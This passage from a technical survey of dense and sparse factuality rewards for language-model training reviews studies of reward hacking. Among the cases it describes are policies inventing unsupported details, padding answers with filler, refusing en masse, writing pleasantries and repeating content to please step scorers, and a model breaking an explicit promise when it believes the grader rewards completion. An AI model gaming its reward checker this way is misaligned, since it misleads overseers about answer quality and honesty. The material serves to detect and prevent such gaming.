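Two supported facts with the same r = 0.9 can contribute different amounts to the average. A fact that rests on a single sentence, with Δ = 0.8, contributes 0.86. A fact that appears in several sentences contributes only 0.28, because removing one of them makes no difference. The policy can therefore get more reward by paraphrasing isolated sentences than by stating facts the evidence confirms repeatedly.

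The incentive is more worrying for false claims. If an invented detail appears nowhere in the evidence, the verifier should score it low both with and without the removed sentence. Δ is then close to zero, and a claim with r = −0.9 gets a penalty of 0.28 instead of the 0.86 it would get with Δ = 0.8. The policy could cut its penalty by two thirds by replacing errors that depend on a particular sentence with invented details that are not in the evidence. Such details would also keep a positive advantage in a good response, as in the example above.

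The training records don't show whether this happened. The average weight was 0.512, which *FARCA* takes as a sign that the estimates remained useful, but the average could also stay stable if the policy had learned which false claims receive low weights. By definition, half the facts in the calibration set had a Δ at or above the median, but only 36.3% of facts exceeded it during training, so the two sets evidently differed. The human labels came from the pilot, which used a different model that had not trained on this reward. A direct test would require human labels for facts from the end of training, to check whether verdicts with a large Δ are still more accurate. It would also need a longer run, since one pass over 2,000 factual questions gives the policy little time to find such a weakness.

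## Signs that a model is exploiting the reward

Human labels for claims from the end of a training run are the most direct evidence of exploitation, but they are expensive, so developers mostly rely on indirect signs. The basic sign is that the training reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off or falls, a pattern researchers first studied in RLHF.

### The record from human feedback

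Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimized a policy against the smaller models. The large model's score for the policy's responses rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the large model's score during reinforcement learning fitted

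R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and at 2.7 times that distance the whole improvement has disappeared. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings.

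*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Other studies looked at how models earned the extra reward. Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the reward gain in RLHF came from longer answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training made wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time to check them, without making the model more accurate.

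More recent work tests whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. This is hard to see from behaviour, because when the grader is right, a model that aims for its approval acts just like one that aims to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

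They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the model could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded.

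None of these models was trained on claim checks, but the result suggests that a model trained against a claim checker could learn which statements the checker accepts. Such a model would look honest wherever the checker is accurate, so tests on the kinds of claims the checker gets wrong are more informative than a larger sample of ordinary claims.

### Why summed step scores favour some kinds of step

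The clearest record of dense rewards going wrong comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Theirs was trained on human judgments of whether each step was correct. They compared the usual return-to-go, which sums the scores, with their own method, PURE, which uses the lowest score.

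One solution from their training shows the difference. Its first three steps plan the work, and the other six carry it out. The last two columns show the credit each step receives before any baseline is applied.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
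| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, training makes the planning steps more likely and the working steps less likely. The three planning steps add up to 2.71 and the full solution to 2.54, so the model would have scored higher by stopping before it solved anything, and higher still if the plan had been longer.

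When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### The minimum rule and its limits

PURE replaces each step's score r_i with

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

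and then sums as usual. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. It is 1 in the table and was 0.1 in the main experiments. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Every step up to and including the worst one then has the lowest score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero. Adding a well-scored step can no longer raise the total.

The rule breaks the timing condition because a step's weight depends on the scores of later steps. If the lowest score so far is −0.5 and the next step scores −0.7, the minimum falls by only 0.2. But at a very low temperature, the new step's return is −0.7, whereas it would have been zero if the step had scored well. Rewarding each change in the running minimum would give the new step the correct −0.2.

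The minimum rule also makes a solution's score depend on a single verdict, which may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues call the negatively scored steps in their example incorrect, but the solution's final answer, 6 − 5i, is right.

The rule also does not remove the incentive to stop early. The three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the full solution has a minimum of −0.70. PURE stops a model from accumulating reward by adding steps, but a short response with no steps that the scorer marks down still scores higher than a solution with one doubtful step.

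### Three ways to exploit a step scorer

The first hack that Cheng and colleagues saw was thinking without solving, which happened when scores were summed. In one response, the model spent seven steps explaining which trigonometric identities would help with a calculation but never did the calculation.

The second exploit was to write the whole solution as one step. The software began a new step at every blank line, and the model learned to leave no blank lines. This appeared when they subtracted the other responses' average score per step from each step's reward. A ten-step response loses that average ten times and a one-step response loses it once, so two responses with the same total can receive different advantages. Subtracting a baseline per token, scaled by the maximum length instead of the response's own length, fixed the problem. A claim-based reward with an average deducted per claim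 could have the same flaw, since a model can pack several facts into what the extractor treats as one claim.

In the third hack, the model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." instead of addressing the problem, or wrote nothing. The pleasantries scored well because they contained no errors and the scorer, which reads from left to right, judges each step without information about whether more will follow.

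Training with PURE and only process scores went well for over 200 steps, but the third hack appeared at step 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only process scores.

Adding a reward for correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the best average on the five benchmarks, 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for process scores alone and 48.3% for final answers alone. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method solved 33 of 40 problems and the others solved 24. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combined method also came first for two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points, so it probably improves accuracy somewhat, but the evidence that it improves stability is stronger.

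When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores, even a run that included the correct answers collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, a few very long, repetitive responses had reached the right answer and earned full reward. The model then learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving such responses zero reward helped little, because the model began to repeat the same content in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

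### Process reward up, results down

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found a slower failure in a model that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cut points, and finishing the edit with sound and transitions. The model worked over many turns, using tools to inspect the footage. One language model scored each turn. The finished work received a separate score from fixed rules, another language model or both, depending on the task.

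Each turn's advantage was the GRPO advantage for the finished work plus λ times a normalized score for that turn, with λ = 0.5. The turn scores helped at first. After update 30, they kept rising while the scores for finished work fell. The model had learned to reason at length and inspect more footage, which the turn judge rewarded, and it often used up its budget before delivering anything. In a second version, the researchers kept λ at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to zero by update 30, and then used only the advantage for the finished work.

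| Training | Overall score | Choosing shots | Finishing the edit | Turns per task | Stopped by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, faded out | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the model was worse at choosing shots after training than before. Its score of 0.482 is close to the 0.478 it would have received for selecting every available shot.

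The turn scores were direct credit, which helps to explain the failure. A turn spent looking at more footage received its own good score but was not penalized for the harm it did later, except through the advantage that all turns shared. Fading the scores out removed this distortion. From update 30 the model was rewarded only for the finished work, so the turn scores could affect where it started from but not which policy was best. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after looking at the failed run, and a developer with a new task would have to find the right interval again.

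The number of turns can rise because a model is exploiting the reward or because the software around it is faulty. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks on a computer's command line and gave 1/20 of a point for each automated test passed, much like a bonus for each supported claim. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the agents prolonged their work to pass more tests. In another run, the number of turns rose from 22 to 30 because agents repeated work they had lost track of. The software was supposed to summarize their earlier work when the text became too long, but 98.3% of the full summaries failed. Yang and colleagues point out that a length penalty would not have fixed this fault.

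### Five factuality methods on a common benchmark

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* is the broadest test of whether factuality rewards improve factual accuracy. It first rebuilds five methods in their original settings, then applies all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign learn from fixed sets of better and worse answers, while KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The common benchmark has 495 requests for biographies, 253 other fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca-Fact), and 1,817 short questions.

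For the long answers, the researchers used VeriScore and then had a language model remove claims that did not address the prompt. The table shows precision before and after that step.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
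| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% |

For the trained models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. These models showed only one significant gain over the untrained model, an increase of 0.017 in F1 on relevant biography claims with the reward of Chen and colleagues. That gain disappeared when the researchers raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

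The model trained on this reward put filler in 36% of its biographies, and in the most extreme cases it wrote that it knew nothing about the person and changed the subject. In a first run that left out the relevance part of the reward, the model was asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, and it explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factuality part gave this answer 0.93, and the relevance part could have added no more than 0.1. In the full version, the reward also rose with the number of filler claims.

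These results show that filler increases this reward, but they are weaker evidence that training produced the filler. The 36% share was the lowest among the methods that write long answers, and the highest was 46%. When the filler was removed from biographies, the untrained model also lost more precision than this method did, 6.8 points compared with 4.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model lost less, 12.7 points compared with 15.3. A developer who measured filler only at the end of training could easily blame the reward for filler that the model already produced before training.

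KnowRL's reward favours declining to answer when the model is less than two-thirds confident. In four of the researchers' five runs, 97% to 100% of responses were refusals by the end. These runs used a high learning rate or skipped an initial stage of imitating examples. With that stage and a lower learning rate, refusals stayed at 0.2%, so an incentive in the reward may not show up under cautious training settings. Accuracy scores that leave out refusals can hide this failure. On 500 short questions, the released KnowRL model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but refusals rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

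FAITH answered requests for biographies with about three words, which gave it the highest precision on that task. The shortening happened in the imitation stage, where the examples were short answers and the average biography fell from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning left the average at 3, so the reward did not cause the shortening, even though it accepts an answer that is only part of the correct one.

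The comparison doesn't rule out the large published gains of Chen and colleagues' method, because the researchers shortened its training and updated only a small set of added parameters. They also trained each method only once. The drop of 4 to 15 points is an upper bound because the relevance filter was too strict. In a human review, annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

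### Fixes that move the problem

The obvious response to answers that are too long or too full of filler is to penalize length or filler. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a learned preference reward and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They tried three values of λ, with four random seeds for each.

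| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused these effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change either, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour a confident tone anyway.

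Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if every response's true quality is known. The proof keeps the reward and the test responses the same and changes only the reference model. With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on both the reward and the reference model, so the same repaired reward can lead one model to better answers and another to worse ones. Developers therefore have to examine the policy's responses after it has trained on the repaired reward, and measure features that the repair did not target. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence.

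Their experiment used a preference reward, but rewards from claim checks can be exploited in similar ways. A fixed penalty per claim can lead to longer claims, and a larger penalty for errors can lead to vaguer ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a person's exact date of birth and 99% sure of the decade. With +1 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, the exact date has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the decade has 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96. If the designer values a true date at 1 and a true decade at 0.3, with the same penalty for errors, the intended scores are 0.6 and about 0.27. The reward therefore favours the less useful answer, and raising the penalty increases that answer's advantage.

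### What to measure during a run

Every measurement should also be taken before training, on the same prompts, because the model may already write filler or refuse. Measures that are quick to compute, such as length, claim count, repetition and the share of cut-off answers, should run at every update. PURE's last collapse took five updates, so a check every fifty updates would have found it only after it had happened.

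A held-out checker is a second claim checker whose verdicts are never used in the reward. It should use a different model and different evidence, because a copy of the training checker would repeat its mistakes. These differences will make the two checkers disagree from the start. When the five-method study replaced web search with Wikipedia, for example, precision for long answers fell by about twenty points and the ranking of methods changed. The warning sign is therefore a gap between the checkers that grows during training. Human labels for a sample of the disputed claims can then show which checker is wrong.

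The table lists likely causes to check first. Several causes produce the same symptom, so it helps to read some of the affected answers before changing the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward | Measurement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims per answer, with more errors | A bonus for each claim, with too small a penalty for false ones | Supported and unsupported claims per answer, counted separately | Raise the penalty to match the confidence the designer requires |
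| Fewer claims per answer | Precision or an all-or-nothing score; a checker that rejects true claims | Claim count and coverage of a fixed list of facts | Score each claim separately or reward coverage; correct for the checker's error rates |
| True claims that don't answer the question | Verdicts on truth alone, or a relevance bonus that filler can outweigh | Share of supported claims that a separate judge finds irrelevant | Give credit only to claims that are both supported and relevant |
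| More tokens per claim | The claim's score placed on every token, or a cost per claim | Average tokens per claim, and facts per claim in a hand-checked sample | Place the score once, at the claim's last token; split combined claims before scoring |
| More refusals | Declining earns more than an uncertain answer | Refusals on questions the untrained model answered correctly; correct answers as a share of all questions | Lower the reward for declining; reduce the learning rate |
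| Vague wording | A vague true claim earns as much as an exact one | Share of claims with a specific name, date or number | Give exact claims more credit |
| Answers cut off at the limit, or repetition | Good scores for steps without any cost for not finishing | Share of cut-off answers; repeated content, including paraphrases | Fade out the step scores; reward the finished answer |
| Training reward rises but the held-out checker's score doesn't | Errors in the training checker that the model has found | The gap between the two checkers over time, with human labels where they disagree | Return to an earlier version of the model, correct the checker, and add trusted labels for some prompts |
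| A new problem after a repair | The penalty moved the model towards a related feature | Length, stated confidence and accuracy on free-form questions, before and after the repair | Weaken or redesign the penalty, then train briefly and measure again |

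## Choosing between dense and sparse rewards

Developers accept the extra risks of dense rewards because they expect the model to learn faster or end up better. Early experiments supported this, although they mostly counted training steps and not how much compute each step used.

### The early case for dense rewards

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested sentence-level rewards on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 continued prompts that often lead to offensive text, and a classifier rated the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. The sparse reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The dense reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text up to and including it. These differences sum to a constant minus the final toxicity, so the two rewards have the same best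 policy, as under the RED rule.

The researchers trained with PPO, sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the sparse reward and 0.081 with the dense one. The dense reward also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. Since both rewards rank all texts identically, this is good evidence that changing only where the reward is placed can help PPO, even on texts of at most 48 tokens.

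In the second task, T5-large answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, unsupported sentences and missing information, and three reward models learned to predict these marks. Each phrase received +0.3 or −0.3 for relevance, and each sentence received +0.5 or −0.5 for accuracy. The whole answer received a score for completeness. Compared with answers from a model trained on ordinary preferences, annotators rated the resulting model's answers better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest.

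This comparison changed the content of the reward as well as its density. The preference model correctly predicted which answer people preferred in only 57.2% of comparisons, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own comparisons. Some of the gain may therefore come from a more accurate reward.

The phrase and sentence rewards also grow with the length of the answer. A relevant sentence of one phrase earns 0.3 for relevance and an expected 0.5(2p − 1) for accuracy, where p is the probability that the phrase is true, so adding it raises the expected reward whenever p is above 0.2. A true but irrelevant sentence of one phrase still earns 0.2. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became about three quarters longer.

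In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) designed a step reward for mathematics that equals the change in the probability that a second policy, called the prover, will reach the right answer. A step that raises the prover's success rate from 40% to 60% earns +0.2, while one that only restates the question earns nothing.

Over a whole solution, these rewards sum to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. If they were used as ordinary rewards with full returns-to-go, they would only be safe shaping. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only for its own progress, multiply that credit by a weight and add it to the usual credit for the final answer. The progress term is therefore direct credit, which is why the choice of prover matters. If the prover is the policy being trained, the update points, on average, in the same direction as with final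 answers alone. If the prover nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, almost every step gets zero progress credit. A prover of moderate ability worked best. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for training a 9-billion-parameter one.

Gemma models trained with progress rewards were over 6 points more accurate than those trained on outcome rewards alone, and they learned five to six times as fast. Earlier automated step rewards had added only 1 to 2 points. But the speed-up is measured in training steps, so it doesn't include the many partial solutions the researchers had to complete to train a predictor of progress.

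They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. A strong prover can succeed from almost any point, so every restatement of the question earned a high reward. The trained model only rephrased the questions instead of solving them.

### When learning needs step-level labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the general result behind that failure. They prove that the best policy stays the same when the reward is the advantage function of any fixed policy, which is the change each step makes to that policy's expected result. For text, this follows from the equal-sum test, because the rewards add up to the final score minus a number that depends only on the prompt. They also construct a task where using the expected result itself as the step reward makes a different policy optimal. That policy scores at least a third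 of a point below the true best, on a task where the maximum total is 1.

The same thing can happen with claims. Suppose the intended score is 1 for an answer without errors, and each claim's reward is the current chance that the finished answer will be error-free. An answer consisting of one certain claim earns 1. An answer with ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 60% chance of being error-free, so each claim has an expected reward of 0.6, for an expected total of 6. Rewarding the change in that chance instead would give the one-claim answer the higher expected total, as intended.

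The main theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns how much data learning requires. Suppose a developer has n responses, each with only a total score, and fits a model of step rewards whose sums match those totals. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is then at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes that step in that situation to how often the policy that produced the data does. Bounds for methods that learn from step labels depend on C and n in much the same way, so in theory step labels save at most a factor polynomial in H.

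That factor can be large. For a fixed error, the bound requires data in proportion to H³, which is 27,000 for 30 steps. C is a bigger obstacle. In a game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, which can keep C low. In text, each state contains everything written so far, so C becomes a ratio between the probabilities of complete responses, as Jia and colleagues point out. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two wordings at each of 20 places and the new policy always picks the same one. C is then 2²⁰, or about a million, and the bound guarantees very little, with or without step labels. The theorem gives good reason not to assume that training requires step labels, but it doesn't show whether they help in practice.

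### Dense rewards at equal cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful practical test so far in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with up to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in advance. The tasks were math problems with numeric answers, and the baseline was GRPO with a reward for the final answer only.

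For their main dense reward, they cut each solution into six segments. At each of the five cuts, the model wrote four continuations, and the share that reached the right answer estimated the chance of success from there. Each segment's credit was the change in that chance, added to the solution's GRPO advantage. This is a progress reward with the trained policy as its own prover. By Setlur and colleagues' argument, it should leave the direction of the average update largely unchanged, so most of its benefit per update should come from reducing noise.

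On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward led the baseline by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens the model generated, so with the same token budget, the dense version made 50 updates compared with the baseline's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind.

Tokens exaggerate the difference in cost, because the software only generates and scores the continuations and never trains on them. At equal training time, the dense reward trailed by 7.8 points. Using fewer continuations narrowed the gap, as a repeat with twelve new random seeds shows:

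| Continuations per cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time | Predicted efficiency per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 | 0.45 |

These comparisons stop the baseline early, once it has trained for as long as the dense version takes to use up its tokens. In another study, the dense versions could train for as long as the baseline takes to use its whole token budget. The version with four continuations still trailed the baseline by 3.3 points. Two versions that needed less compute trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference was within the noise.

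Singh and colleagues also tested dense rewards that need no continuations. They used a simple regression on the model's internal activations to predict the chance of success at each cut. At equal tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind the baseline and another finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the regression increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time the two versions trailed the baseline by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

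### Why a good gradient can still give a bad run

Before starting full training runs, a developer can check whether a dense reward's update points in a useful direction. Singh and colleagues examined two such tests, both of which compare the update with a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient.

The alignment test first removes from both everything that a developer could achieve by reweighting whole responses. It then measures the cosine of the angle between the remainders, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The continuation-based reward had a cosine of 0.84. Shuffling the same credits within each response lowered it to −0.01, so the test is sensitive to whether credits are placed correctly.

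The efficiency test also takes noise into account. For an update u and estimated gradient h, it computes

(average of u · h)² / average of ‖u‖²

Noise makes an update larger without increasing its average progress, which lowers the ratio. The reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as the baseline per update but only 0.15 times as efficient per token. The test ranked the three versions in the table correctly, but when the researchers used these ratios to predict accuracy, they overestimated it for all five rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. Errors of that size can hide the gains a developer hopes to find, or make them appear when there are none.

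Alignment was an even weaker guide to the right weight. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the dense credits to the GRPO advantages with different weights. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave results equivalent to the baseline's within 3 points. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points lower. Across checkpoints from high-weight training, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1. The policy also became much more random, and its KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

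The mathematics of the test partly explains this. A cosine doesn't depend on size, so multiplying the dense term by five can't change it. The test also removes the part of the update that comes from the final answer, so it can't detect when the dense term outweighs that part. Singh and colleagues interpret the growing randomness and distance as signs of over-optimization. The way they scaled the credits may have contributed. In this experiment, they subtracted each response's average credit from its segments' credits and divided by the largest value. In a successful solution, a harmless segment can then get a negative credit just because other segments raised the chance of success. At a weight of 5, that credit can outweigh the positive advantage for the right answer.

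### What carries over to claim checks

The result on computing time applies poorly to claim checks. A developer who scores responses by checking their claims already has all the verdicts. Assigning them to tokens only requires finding each claim in the text, which a program can do, or the checker can do in a slightly longer reply. The dense and sparse versions of a claim score therefore take nearly the same time to compute. Claim checking does take longer than judging the whole answer once, so a developer choosing between those two methods still has to compare them at equal training time.

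Placing rewards on specific tokens doesn't guarantee a large benefit either, even when it takes no extra compute. Even if the continuations had required no compute, the gain in this setting would have been only about 1.5 points. Claim checks might help more, since a long answer can contain several unrelated errors, whereas a mathematical solution has one final result. For example, BALTO was more faithful than response-level GRPO on all three of its benchmarks, although the comparison didn't match the methods for training time.

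The warning about weight applies to claim rewards because FARCA and several other methods add token credits to a response-level advantage. If those credits are too large, they can distort the objective even when the checker is accurate and takes little compute. A developer should therefore try several weights and judge each one by the trained model's answers rather than by the gradient on one batch.

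Singh and colleagues found a problem in their answer checker. The prompt asked for a boxed answer, but the checker accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers, with the sparse reward as well as with other methods. A strict checker stopped the drift without lowering accuracy. A claim checker that accepts loosely worded claims could cause a similar drift, and switching to a sparse reward would not prevent it.

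The most useful alternative they found was to change the prompts instead of how credit was assigned. With equal token budgets, training on the candidate prompts with predicted success rates nearest 50% raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B. The gain appeared mainly when the model failed on most of the candidate prompts. It mostly reflected faster early learning, since a baseline with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point.

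### Binary RAR: one verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for a sparse factuality reward. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer at once with eight passages from web pages that the researchers collected before training. Because it doesn't extract and check claims separately, the reward system processed answers two to four times as fast as one based on VeriScore.

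An empty answer and "I don't know" both earn the full point, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to include facts. Only the KL penalty does. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with such a penalty, a full point multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/β), which is exp(1000) at the β = 0.001 the researchers used for Qwen3-8B. The best policy is therefore almost exactly the reference model with all contradicted answers removed. The relative probabilities of the remaining answers don't change, so the reward doesn't favor filler or brevity as such.

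Removing contradicted answers still shortens the average answer, because long answers are more likely to contain an error. Suppose the reference model writes twenty claims 90% of the time and five claims 10% of the time. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, the share of short answers rises from 10% to 19%. If each is only 80% likely to be true, it rises to 76%. The policy's answers therefore become shorter mainly on topics where its claims are less accurate, which most designers would want.

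Qwen3-8B's biographies fit this pattern. After training, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a continuous VeriScore reward, using GRPO for both. The first two columns give hallucination rates, measured as the share of false claims in long answers and of wrong replies to short questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the quality of general answers. The last column averages ten tests, including AlpacaEval, that cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

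| Model and reward | Long answers | Short questions | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Models trained with binary RAR hallucinated less in every comparison and kept their other skills nearly intact. For Qwen3-8B, the difference on long answers was only 3 points, and the clearest advantage was in general answer quality. The model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer, safer text and sometimes added true but irrelevant facts.

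The large gain on short questions comes from abstention. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about mostly obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was right as often as before training, so the training had not reduced its factual knowledge.

The two rewards differ in more than density. The binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions, while VeriScore splits the answer into claims and counts those that lack support. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried some intermediate versions. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail mark at 50% still lowered answer quality, and so did rewarding the share of claims without contradictions. Rating the whole answer's factuality from 0 to 10 let the model gain reward by writing in a style the checker scored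 higher. The benefit seems to require both judging the answer as a whole and scoring it all-or-nothing. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues don't describe a separate relevance reward for the VeriScore version, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had needed one to keep answer quality up.

The KL penalty was hard to set. In one experiment, the model gave very short, uninformative answers at β = 0.001 but not at 0.003. The formula gives almost the same best policy for both values, so the difference probably comes from the training process. Many policies avoid contradictions, and a weak penalty does little to move the model towards the most detailed of them. Qwen3-8B kept its answer quality at 0.001 in the main experiment, so a developer has to tune β for each model. The researchers also stopped training early if any skill dropped by more than 10%.

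Binary RAR is an all-or-nothing score, so it gives no credit for removing nine errors out of ten. It also ignores claims that the documents don't mention, which encourages guessing about obscure details.

Later results are less favourable to Binary RAR. *Only Say What You Know* includes it and a continuous VeriScore reward as baselines on five benchmarks of long answers. The scores are averages of F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims:

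| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

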